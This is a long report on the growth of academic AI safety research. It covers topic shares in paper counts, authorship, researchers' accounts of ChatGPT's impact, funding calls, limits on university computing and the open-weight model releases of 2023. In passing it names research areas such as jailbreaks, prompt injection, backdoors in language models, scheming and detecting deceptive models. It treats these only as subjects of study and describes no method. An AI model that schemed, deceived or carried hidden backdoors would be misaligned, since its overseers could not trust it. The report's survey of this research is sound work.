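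### Shares and numbers

The two narrow counts agree on growth but differ on what safety researchers were studying at the start. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva found that interpretability already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020.

Part of the explanation is that these years contain very few papers. For 2020, the three-conference count has 26 and Silva has 34, so moving three or four papers from one heading to another could change which topic comes first. Conference coverage can't explain much of the difference, because both corpora contain 3,669 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2020.

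The scope rules explain more of interpretability's early share. Silva counts interpretability research as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even when the model is a toy, but counts robustness research only when it concerns language models or agents, which few people were attacking in 2020. The early figures therefore leave out most robustness research, which raises interpretability's share. Over all years, the three-conference count includes 298 papers on adversarial robustness, while Silva includes 127, from more conferences but a shorter period.

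Silva concludes that safety researchers moved from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. The percentages seem to support this, but the total number of papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, so a topic's share could fall even as the number of papers on it rose.

| Topic | Share, 2020 | Share, 2025 | Papers, 2020 | Papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 55.9% | 32.5% | about 19 | about 417 |
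| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% | about 6 | about 8 |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluation | 18% | 60% | about 6 | about 769 |

The number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold, to 417, but the total number of papers grew about 38-fold, so interpretability's share fell by more than two-fifths. The fall in share does not mean that researchers abandoned the subject.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and choose. Its share of papers fell almost to zero because the rest of the field grew, while the number of papers on it went from about six to about eight. There is no sign in these figures that a group of theorists gave up the subject for language models, but the counts don't track individual researchers. Those who wrote the first six papers may have left and been replaced by others.

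Only the third row shows a very steep rise, and the scope rules affect it most. Its six papers for 2020 exclude attacks on image classifiers, while its 769 for 2025 include attacks on chatbots. CSET counted 4,406 papers on adversarial examples, which gives an idea of how much earlier work on attacks and defences a narrow definition can exclude. The rise in research on attacking and training language models is real, but research on attacks in general must have grown much less than the table suggests.

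### Who wrote the new papers

To see how much of the growth came from the established safety community, the three-conference count used a full-text search of its safety papers for author affiliations and acknowledgments that matched a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to something on the list. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers that could be retrieved had one.

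Papers without a tie to the established community rose from 4 to 804, accounting for about 85% of the increase. The team thinks it missed around a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the number of papers with a tie only from 150 to about 167. The established community publishes far more than it did, but its papers are now a small share of the total.

The list includes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but also Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, and the other 85% could have come from universities or from companies not known for safety work. ETO's figures suggest that universities are the more likely source. Of the ten organisations with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024, eight were universities or academies and two were companies. Carnegie Mellon led with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. Microsoft had 326. These figures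 use the broad definition, so they may describe a somewhat different group of authors. They also show growth in countries that seldom appear in histories of the field. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles with an American author grew by 66%, those with a Chinese author by 365%, and those with an Indian author by 1,481%, though from a much smaller base.

Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 people on the 6,442 safety and ethics papers they studied, and only 4,564 of them had written more than one. Some of the other 78% were newcomers who hadn't yet had time to publish again, and others were probably students or collaborators who did one piece of work on a paper. An established image researcher who wrote a single paper on jailbreaks would also be in this group. The figure suggests that most authors in the area don't specialise in it, which makes it harder to speak of a fixed group of academics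 who changed subject.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) with five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability, which they defined broadly to include bias, privacy and policy.

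This count divides the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. The universities produced 438 safety and reliability papers and the companies 255. Safety made up 12% of the universities' work on generative AI and 16% of the companies'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while most of the influential work on ethics and bias came from universities.

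The companies had a large influence for the number of papers they published. For generative AI as a whole, other papers had cited their work 119,845 times and the universities' work 78,858 times, although the universities had published more than twice as many papers. The true gap is wider because the data omitted the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. The companies plausibly supplied many of the methods, while the universities produced a large share of the papers. Citations can't confirm that academics took their topics from companies, since researchers also cite a paper when they use its model or criticise its claims.

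This comparison can't show a move from images to language either. Strauss and colleagues searched for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", so nearly all the papers they collected were about language models from the start. They also noticed that several of the organisations published less between 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind most of all, possibly to keep results from competitors. If companies publish less of their research, universities' share of later counts will grow even if universities publish no more than before.

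### How safety papers measure safety

Silva also recorded the kind of evidence each abstract described. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, which are scores a program can calculate, such as the proportion of jailbreak attempts that succeed. Among ethics papers, 68.5% did. Only 1.1% of safety papers reported studies of people, 0.8% used evidence from systems in real use, and 0.4% audited a system. Each of these three kinds of evidence appeared in about 5% to 10% of ethics papers.

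Silva sees this as a sign of a narrow field that measures models and gives little attention to the people they affect. The figures support that description, at least of what researchers put in their abstracts. They don't show that this focus began with language models, because the 93.8% combines all six years. Goodfellow's 2014 experiment on altered digits also used an automated metric. Image researchers were used to testing on a fixed set of inputs and measuring an error rate, and those who moved from altered pictures to jailbreaks could keep much the same kind of experiment.

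Automated scores may also help explain which topics grew. A university group can run a jailbreak test many times in a day and compare the results with other groups'. It is harder to score whether a model is scheming, or whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Silva found only 28 papers in total on scheming, control of uncooperative models, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, or 1.3% of all papers counted. In the three-conference count, which runs into 2026, these four topics account for 101 papers, or 4.3%. Both figures probably understate the work, because companies and independent groups often publish this kind of research as reports or blog posts. Silva also excluded workshops and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where new tests of dangerous capabilities might well appear.

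Strauss and colleagues found a similar gap using a different method. They searched for papers on issues that arise once people are using a system, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Such papers made up 6% of the universities' work on generative AI and 4% of the companies'. The team searched titles and abstracts for a short list of words, so they will have missed some papers. They think the shares are low because companies hold nearly all the records of how people use these systems and have commercial reasons not to publish what they learn from them.

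### The missing count

None of these counts applies one definition to university papers from 2016 to 2026. CSET's clusters start before 2016 but stop in 2021, and they include papers from companies. ETO's figures begin in 2018. The narrow counts begin in 2019 and 2020, after robustness research had begun to grow quickly, and they exclude most of that research. Strauss and colleagues separate universities from companies, but only for generative AI. Joining an early count to a later one would be worse than using either alone, because the definition would change in the middle of the period.

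Most of the materials for a better count already exist. The conferences publish their papers, language models can sort them cheaply, and Silva has promised to release data that include the reliability class, so that others can add that class back to safety. Someone would still have to extend the sorting back to 2016 and identify the papers that university authors led. Recording the system under study separately from the topic would also help. The count would then distinguish robustness research on image classifiers from robustness research on language models, and a researcher's move from one to the other would appear as a change of system under any definition of safety.

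## How researchers describe the effect of ChatGPT, and which groups changed subject

The evidence for why researchers chose their subjects comes from surveys, interviews and essays, since counts of papers don't record reasons. Most of the researchers who have spoken at length about ChatGPT's effect work in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and few of them were safety researchers at the time. Their accounts are relevant because NLP is a likely source of the many newcomers to safety research, but their reasons may differ from those of someone who had spent years on image classifiers.

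### Language researchers in mid-2022

About six months before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with some 30 contentious statements about their field (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). They analysed responses from 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-written at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Nearly three-quarters worked in academia. The sample had too many Americans (58%, against 35% of the members of the field's professional association) and probably too many users of Twitter, where 37% of respondents had heard about the survey.

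Only 17% of respondents who took a side agreed that scaling up existing methods, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. About 72% thought the field gave scale too much attention, and 74% thought private firms had too much influence. Most (82%) expected the most-cited papers of the next ten years to come from industry.

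Many of the same people took the risks seriously. In the survey, 58% thought that artificial general intelligence, which respondents could define for themselves, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. And 36% found it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues pointed readers to the 2016 problem list, among other works, for the reasons behind such worries. In addition, 31% of respondents had recently worked on interpretability or related analysis. Language researchers were therefore already familiar with these subjects before ChatGPT. However, it is easy to agree that a subject deserves priority, and the survey had no question about what respondents planned to work on themselves.

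### The reasons they gave

Two sets of interviews cover what came next. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. ChatGPT happened to be released at the start of this period. About 69% of the interviewees were academics. All had at least three publications and worked at Western institutions, mostly in North America. Gururaja and colleagues note that they only heard from people who had succeeded and stayed in the field. Quanta Magazine (2025) later published an oral history with 19 current and former NLP researchers. Its writer spent four months on it, according to *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA*, in the newsletter Curious For Living. The 19 include Julian Michael and Sam Bowman, who had helped to run the 2022 survey, so the survey and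 the oral history aren't fully independent.

In the oral history, researchers complained that ChatGPT made older tasks obsolete. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that problems a large share of researchers were working on disappeared in a day. A week after the release, he heard someone at a big NLP conference ask whether it would be the last one. Thomas McCoy, who teaches linguistics at Yale, said that competition often ends a single project, but that ChatGPT had ended entire types of research.

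Other researchers date the shock to before ChatGPT. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 in 2020 on the dissertation topics of his recent doctoral students, and concluded that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. He felt prepared when ChatGPT arrived. Michael remembered researchers dropping many projects in 2018, when Google released BERT, a much smaller language model. By these accounts, ChatGPT was the third such shock in about four years, though it reached far more people than the others. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen, however, doesn't think anyone has solved language, and most of the researchers Gururaja and colleagues asked said that a model can solve a benchmark but rarely, if ever, the underlying problem.

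A second attraction was a system that worked well enough to be worth studying. The researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described a cycle that follows each breakthrough. People first apply the new method to every task they can find. When the results stop surprising them, they study its flaws, including its biases, its cost and the difficulty of seeing how it works. One interviewee had seen the first part of this cycle in computer vision after AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard way to classify images. If this pattern is general, research on how language models fail would have grown after any large success, so it is harder to say how much of the growth ChatGPT caused. Researchers had also begun to concentrate on a few models before ChatGPT. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the field's main archive cited BERT.

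ChatGPT may have mattered more by changing what counted as respectable work. Bowman recalled that colleagues disapproved for a while of papers mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private product that researchers had to pay to use. Rogers thought that testing GPT-3 was free product testing for the company. In December 2023 Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, saw little except prompting and evaluation of language models at the same conference that Beltagy had attended a year earlier. Open-weight models had also come out in between, so ChatGPT wasn't the only cause of the change.

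Public attention quickly changed researchers' working lives. Emily Bender of the University of Washington counted only five working days without a media request between January and June 2023, and Callison-Burch testified before Congress. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University had hardly ever spoken to a journalist before ChatGPT, and afterwards she appeared on *60 Minutes*. She noticed that researchers had begun choosing paper titles to appeal to journalists and Silicon Valley enthusiasts, which is evidence that attention affected how people presented their work. None of these researchers said they had changed subject to get attention, though few would admit to that motive.

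There is less evidence that students asked for projects on language models than that they were anxious. Members of one American laboratory wrote *Has It All Been Solved?* (2023) partly because they were hearing "What should I work on?" much more often than before. Li, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Defining a New NLP Playground*, thought the change had put doctoral students at a particular disadvantage, and proposed more than 20 dissertation topics. According to Dugan, students well into their dissertations had to change direction sharply. Some formed support groups, and although nobody he knew left, some became cynical and stopped trying very hard. Students need a topic that will last several years, so they have good reason to avoid one that the next model might make obsolete.

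But the new models made it easier to start. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said that a new student once needed six months to become productive and now needed a few weeks, and that they could teach people with no background in computer science to build applications by writing prompts. That would help explain how so many authors could publish in the area without specialising in it.

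### Fear of being outspent

Togelius and Yannakakis (2023), in *Choose Your Weapon*, compared an academic whose topic attracts DeepMind or OpenAI to the owner of a small general store when Walmart opens next door. Both are tenured professors who study AI in video games, and they wrote mainly for younger colleagues. They imagined a university group that secures $50,000 for cloud computing, then put the cost of a single experiment, which trained an agent to play Minecraft, at a few hundred thousand dollars. Most experiments also fail the first time. Large projects are also a poor fit for academic careers, because doctoral students need first-author papers and a large project has many contributors but only one first author per paper.

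Togelius and Yannakakis listed about a dozen ways to cope, without ranking them. One was to analyse models that other people had released, either by working out what happens inside them or by constantly finding ways to break them. These are fair descriptions of interpretability and jailbreak research. They thought breaking models was good for society, but recommended it mainly because a small laboratory could afford to do it. Some of the growth in safety papers may therefore have come from researchers who needed an affordable subject and were not especially worried about dangerous AI.

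Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, were more hopeful, because they thought the field had been through something similar before. In 2005 Franz Och of Google presented a translation system trained on well over a trillion words, which made years of other people's research look pointless. Commercial systems dominated the rankings for translation into English for several years, until a university group won convincingly in 2013 with modest hardware and more efficient software. Saphra and colleagues concluded that gaps in computing power are temporary, and urged researchers to work meanwhile on better ways of evaluating models, where careful thought can make up for a lack of money. The comparison may be too comforting, because by their own account the computing needed for large language models has been growing much faster than hardware improves.

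Neither essay is based on a sample, and both were written to encourage colleagues. They do show that interpretability, attacks and evaluation all looked attractive in 2023 because of their low cost. All three grew in the following years, according to the paper counts.

### Robustness researchers had different reasons

Safety researchers have written fewer accounts of this kind. The most direct is *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), by Rando, Zhang and two colleagues, all specialists in attacks on neural networks. They wrote that their field had moved to language models while even its "toy" problem, defending against small changes to an image's pixels, remained largely unsolved. They don't regard the move as progress, since they think the new problems are harder to define, solve and measure. To score an attack on a chatbot, for example, researchers first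 have to agree on what counts as a harmful answer, and they often use another language model to judge the answers.

This account weakens one of the explanations that language researchers gave. Callison-Burch could say that GPT-3 had done his students' work. No model had solved the problem of protecting image classifiers, so the researchers working on it can't have turned to language models because their work was obsolete. They may have wanted a new target after ten years of slow progress, but that is a guess about motives. It is at least as likely that they thought a flaw in a system used by millions of people was more worth finding than one in a laboratory classifier.

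### Five groups

This section traces groups whose members have published profiles, talks or interviews, so they are more prominent than average. Their histories can show that some researchers moved from image robustness to language-model alignment, and roughly when, but not how many did, because someone who wrote two papers on adversarial images and then left research has no profile to consult. Finding the proportion would require listing every author of such papers in a year like 2019 and tracing what each of them did next.

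Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon University was among the leaders in the older work on robustness. A Singapore Conference on AI biography credits him with the first methods for building neural networks with guaranteed robustness, meaning a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer (SCAI, 2025). Eric Wong, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, was still publishing with Kolter on robustness in 2021, when they wrote about learning which kinds of alteration a model should withstand (ML Anthology, *Wong, Eric*).

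In the summer of 2023, Kolter and colleagues published an attack on the safeguards of language models. He opened a talk about it that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Kolter, 2023), by saying that he had worked on adversarial attacks for a long time and "thought I was finally out" before the subject pulled him back in. He was joking, but the remark suggests that he had been moving away from attacks and returned to them because of language models, which would mean he took up his old question with a new system. His 2025 invited talk, *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, went further into language models, with topics that included making a model safer during pretraining.

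Wong now works at the University of Pennsylvania, and his honours reflect the same change of subject. In 2020 his dissertation on provable robustness received an honourable mention for a Carnegie Mellon award. In 2023 a paper he co-wrote on language models' step-by-step reasoning won a conference award, and in 2024 Amazon funded his research on adversarial manipulation of prompts. His 2025 National Science Foundation award is for certified explanations, so he seems to have applied his interest in guarantees to a different problem.

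Florian Tramèr leads a group at ETH Zurich. *Florian Tramèr*, a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences, says his Stanford dissertation was on security and privacy in machine learning. A 2020 study he led, on testing each defence with attacks tailored to it, remains a standard reference for the older work. His group still studies security and privacy, but a visiting student told Calculemus, in *Frontier talks*, that it now works on both with language models and that much of its security research is on prompt injection.

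Tramèr wrote on the Future of Life Institute's *Florian Tramer* page that he is interested in safety because AI systems can go from nearly useless to widely deployable in a very short time. He argued that this makes their future abilities hard to predict, so researchers should start thinking about existential dangers now. The statement is undated and doesn't name ChatGPT, and its description fits both ChatGPT and GPT-3.

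By contrast, Bowman, whose group was at New York University, already worked on language before he took up safety. In the years after BERT, he checked the results that other researchers submitted to a public benchmark, and noticed that the gains came increasingly from scaling up old or simple ideas. He told Quanta that he began to wonder what would happen if this continued for a few years, and expected the stakes to rise. The 2022 survey, which he helped to write, supports his recollection, because it asked about general intelligence and catastrophe before ChatGPT existed. Michael, the survey's first author, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington in the BERT years. He told Quanta that NLP had to some extent become irrelevant, which he found hard to say, and added, "I'm an AI alignment researcher now."

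Kolter and Tramèr continued to study how to make models fail but moved to a different kind of system, while Bowman and Michael took up a new question about the kind of system they already studied. In a count of papers that defined safety narrowly, all four would look like newcomers, though two of them had been doing safety research for years under a broad definition.

Some researchers did not change subject. In a tutorial, researchers at LAMSADE (2025), a laboratory at Paris Dauphine University, still taught defences against small perturbations to images. They described an endless game of cat and mouse between attacks and defences, and presented mathematical guarantees as the way to end it. A tutorial is weaker evidence than a long list of papers, but it shows that some specialists still considered the older problem open. Outside safety research, Togelius and Yannakakis said they were mostly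 staying with games because few large companies were working seriously on them.

### Moves to companies

Several of these researchers also changed employer. Bowman left New York University for Anthropic, and Michael went on to lead a laboratory for safety, evaluations and alignment at Scale AI. Javier Rando moved from Tramèr's department at ETH Zurich to Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the 2021 problem list, moved from Google to Anthropic. Tramèr moved from industry to academia, starting his group in Zurich after a year at Google Brain, according to the Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer* page.

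The pull of industry affected even people who stayed in academia. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas told Quanta that one of his graduate students had considered dropping out, thinking that the real action was in companies, and that he wasn't sure the student was wrong. But researchers could also have less freedom at companies. The clearest case in these accounts of an employer telling a researcher to change subject is Nazneen Rajani's. She was at Hugging Face, which hosts models for other people to download, when ChatGPT appeared. She said that within weeks her manager told her that the firm had dismissed part of its research team, and that to stay she should choose between building base models and training them to follow instructions.

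Kolter joined OpenAI's board while remaining head of the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, which announced the appointment in August 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that he leads a four-person panel that can stop OpenAI from releasing a system the panel finds unsafe. Pavlick and Tal Linzen, whom Quanta also quoted, hold university posts alongside research posts at Google or Google DeepMind. Linzen found it confusing to treat a discussion as scientific when some participants have a stake in a company that could be worth $50 billion. His concern applies to several people quoted here, including those who now work for Anthropic.

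These moves complicate the comparison between universities and companies. The conference version of Rando and colleagues' paper lists two authors at Anthropic and two at ETH Zurich, although Rando's contact address is still at the university. Under the method Strauss and colleagues used, half of that paper would count as Anthropic's.

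## What funders asked for and what computing universities had

Academics may also have moved to language models because grants paid for that work, or because limited computing left them few other questions they could study. Judging by the dates of the main grant calls, grant money probably didn't cause the first steep rise in safety papers, in 2024. Limited computing better explains which language-model questions academics chose than why they chose language models at all.

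### A call for guarantees

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds much university research, posted a call for AI safety research proposals on February 27, 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered American universities and non-profits $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme.

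NSF wanted systems with precise safety guarantees. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and test the claim in simulation or on a prototype. The call covered all machine learning, from hospital software to self-driving vehicles, including large general models that other products build on. In its opening lines, NSF asked for robustness to extreme events and for monitoring, which are close to two of the four headings in the 2021 problem list. However, NSF ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, which excluded the largest topic in CSET's map of the earlier field and presumably most work on jailbreaks.

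Proposals for the first round were due in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, but few of the winners seem to have responded to it. NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million. One, at Harvard, was about generative AI such as ChatGPT, and another, at UCLA and Illinois, was about systems that generate sequences, which probably means text. The other nine covered subjects such as robots, vehicles, power grids, reinforcement learning and unfamiliar data. The announcement doesn't show what unsuccessful applicants proposed, and control engineers have an advantage when a call asks for guarantees, because they already have methods for proving them. Even so, a good deal of new safety money was going to the older problems a year after ChatGPT.

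Language models featured more clearly in the second round, which had proposals due in January 2024. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois. They planned to measure whether a language model recognises unfamiliar situations, gives consistent answers and avoids misleading its users. Recognising unfamiliar inputs is a distribution-shift problem, so part of the project applied an old question to language models. Other second-round money went to older subjects. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems, lists an October 2024 award for combining learning that uses a model of the environment with learning that doesn't.

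### Calls for work on language models

In December 2023 OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme run with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, to fund research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Laboratories and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a $150,000 fellowship, half of it for computing and research costs. The priorities were interpretability, scalable oversight, and weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how a strong model generalises from a weaker model's imperfect supervision. OpenAI listed adversarial robustness among further topics. It required no experience in alignment and said it was actively looking for people new to the subject. Aleksander Madry, who had earlier lectured on adversarial examples and distribution shift, contributed to the call.

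By 2025 the largest American call was almost entirely about language models. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) set aside about $40 million for 21 topics, with grants of $50,000 to $5 million. One group of topics, titled "adversarial machine learning", covered jailbreaks, hidden backdoors in language models, and ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Ten years earlier that title would have suggested altered photographs, but the group included no image projects. The call also offered start-up money for new professors' laboratories, which could shape what those laboratories study for years.

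Schmidt's own foundation had a narrower aim. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on testing and evaluating language models. One recipient was Zico Kolter, whose group had moved from image robustness to jailbreaks in 2023, well before this grant.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, described its Alignment Project in more general terms. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The research questions range from theoretical to experimental, and a mathematician could answer some of them without using a language model. The winners included economists at Yale and MIT who study rules and incentives, and a Stanford team trying to make the results of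 training more predictable.

| Programme | Opened or announced | Money | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | February 2023 | $20 million | Robustness and guarantees for any learning system |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million | Language models and more capable successors |
| AI Safety Science | February 2025 (awards) | $10 million | Tests of language models |
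| Open Philanthropy's technical call | Early 2025 | About $40 million | Language models |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million | Misaligned AI in general, including theory |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | 2026 | Grants of up to $5 million or more | Frontier AI systems |
| Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World | 2026 | Grants of up to $1 million | Groups of interacting agents |

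The last two rows show funders moving toward agents and more capable systems. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences asked for research on why safety training still produces models whose goals fail under pressure or in long interactions. It warned applicants that it would probably reject new benchmarks without a credible argument that they measure what they are meant to. A smaller Schmidt programme, described in *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods of detecting deceptive behaviour in models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint call with Google DeepMind and others, covered risks, including collusion, that arise when agents belonging to different people interact.

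### Whether the money came first

Safety's share of conference papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024. Researchers did most of the work for the 2024 papers before NSF had chosen its first projects or OpenAI had opened its call, so neither programme could have funded much of that increase. The 2025 calls could have contributed to later growth, but the number of papers was already rising quickly by then.

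Researchers also influenced what funders asked for. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that it had seen many researchers switch into safety over the previous few years, and that its list of research areas favoured those its evaluators knew. Such a list partly follows existing research. Funders and academics may also have reacted separately to ChatGPT, so grants and papers could have increased together even if neither caused the other.

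Philanthropic grants also paid for safety research, alongside public calls. In the three-conference count, authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 of about 2,300 safety papers (roughly 5%), far more than any other philanthropic funder. They thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants from pooled donations, in 10 papers and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

These figures are minimums. The count covered only the first part of each paper's acknowledgments. It would usually miss a professor's salary, a doctoral student's departmental stipend or a general research grant, because authors often don't mention such support or because the payer wasn't on the list of safety funders used for the count. It could also miss Open Philanthropy's $5 million for the NSF programme if the recipients thanked only NSF. Even if three times as many papers were tied to Open Philanthropy as the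 count found, about 85% would have no tie to it. Ordinary university funding probably paid for many of those papers, and it leaves academics fairly free to choose their subjects.

By 2025 there were many more willing researchers than grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for 60 awards. Some applicants may have taken up alignment because money was available, while others may have wanted funds to continue existing work on it. Most received no grant, and UK AISI later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

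The amount of money in the calls may have affected the choice of topic more than the existence of the calls. When O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists what $10 million could achieve in two years, eight topics came out as highly important but not achievable with that budget, including understanding how a model reasons internally and several kinds of security engineering. OpenAI's and Schmidt's 2025 programmes each had $10 million in total, divided among many projects. The resulting grants suit tests of existing models better than long attempts to explain them.

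### Shared computing

Most machine-learning experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, says that many researchers outside industry can't pursue advanced safety research because large models are expensive and difficult to run. It gives them free use of a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs, with a support team. Many groups share the cluster, which has under 3% of the chips in a 10,000-chip training run, and even a run of that size is small for pretraining a leading model.

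Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was the first author of the 2021 problem list, and the centre refers applicants to that list for suitable topics. This is better evidence of the list's influence than a citation, because the centre decides who can use its computing cluster. According to the centre's *New Project Approval Form*, users must submit each new project for approval, and work that makes models more capable in general isn't eligible. The 2021 list covers image models as well as language models, so researchers had no reason to drop image research because of these rules. According to one version of the centre's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, capacity was limited, the form was mainly for professors, and the centre wasn't accepting applications at the time.

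The US government also piloted the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers computing and other AI tools. O'Brien and his co-authors name it as one way to subsidise academics' access to the most capable models. Drexel Magazine's *Matthew Stamm and Edward Kim* describes two Drexel University researchers who joined the first cohort of a national pilot, apparently this one. They use brain-inspired algorithms to make language models easier to oversee, and the White House recognised their work in May 2024. The programme's goals included testing AI systems and making them less vulnerable to attack, so it supported safety research directly. It started too late to account for much of the rise in papers in 2024.

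### What one machine can do

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 32 machines, each with eight GPUs that have 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory apiece. Each machine therefore has 640 GB of GPU memory, and a study fits on one machine if it needs no more than that.

Running a model usually takes two bytes of memory per parameter, plus some working space. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB, and one with 70 billion needs about 140 GB. The usual method of retraining every parameter takes roughly 16 bytes each, because the machine also stores the direction of each adjustment and a record of recent ones. That comes to 112 GB for the smaller model and 1,120 GB for the larger. Researchers can avoid needing most of this extra memory by freezing the original parameters and training a small added set, often less than 1% as large. Preference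 training can need more memory than ordinary retraining because it may keep several models loaded at once.

For pretraining, time is a bigger obstacle than memory. By a standard estimate, training takes 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. If each A100 performs about 125 trillion calculations a second, or 40% of its advertised maximum, eight of them perform about 10¹⁵. Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² calculations, or about 16 months on eight A100s. By the same formula, one pass of retraining that model on 13,000 example answers of 500 tokens each takes about five minutes. OpenAI used about that many examples in the first step of InstructGPT.

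| Study | What it needs | On one eight-GPU machine |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a company's model over the internet | Payment for each use | No GPUs needed |
| Prompting a downloaded 70-billion-parameter model, or probing it (training a simple classifier on its internal activity) | About 140 GB, plus working space | Fits |
| Retraining all of a 7-billion-parameter model | About 112 GB, plus working space | Fits |
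| Training a small added set for a 70-billion-parameter model | About 150 GB, plus working space | Fits |
| Retraining all of a 70-billion-parameter model | About 1,120 GB, plus working space | Doesn't fit |
| Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens | About three weeks | Possible, but slow |
| Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens | About 16 months | Impractical |

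Universities can therefore pretrain some language models. One machine is enough for a small model, and the centre's whole cluster could in principle pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model in about two weeks if every other user stopped work. But an experiment on pretraining usually means training several models and comparing them, such as with and without certain text, which multiplies the computing needed. Zhao and Zhang's project is much easier to fit into an academic budget because they planned to retrain open-weight models only slightly and to improve closed ones through prompting alone.

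Experiments on image classifiers needed less computing than later work on language models. A standard image classifier has around 25 million parameters and fits easily on a single GPU, so a group with little computing had a good reason to keep studying them. Scarce computing therefore can't explain why researchers left image classifiers, but it could have steered those who did toward models that someone else had already trained. Research on interpretability, jailbreaks and light retraining can all use such models.

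More computing doesn't help a university study a model's parameters if the company keeps them private. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences both offered to help pay for access to companies' interfaces, which lets a university test a strong model only from outside. OpenAI's 2026 fellowship gives outside researchers a stipend, computing support and credits for the company's interface, but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

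## The open-weight model releases of 2023

Between February and October 2023, five organisations released language models whose weights universities could download and study. The first came out just under three months after ChatGPT.

The 2023 releases lack the comparison group needed for a natural experiment, which measures the effect of an outside event by comparing people it affected with people it didn't. Academics everywhere got the weights at about the same time, and most had already seen ChatGPT. It is more useful to look at what each release added, which studies used it, and why earlier downloadable models had drawn less safety research.

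### From LLaMA to Mistral 7B

| Release | Date in 2023 | Parameters | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 24 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Non-commercial research, by application |
| Alpaca (Stanford) | March 13 | 7 billion | Academic research |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | March 30 | 7 and 13 billion | Non-commercial |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | April (paper) | 16 models, 70 million to 12 billion | Any, including commercial |
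| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 18 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Research and commercial |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | October (paper) | 7 billion | Any, including commercial |

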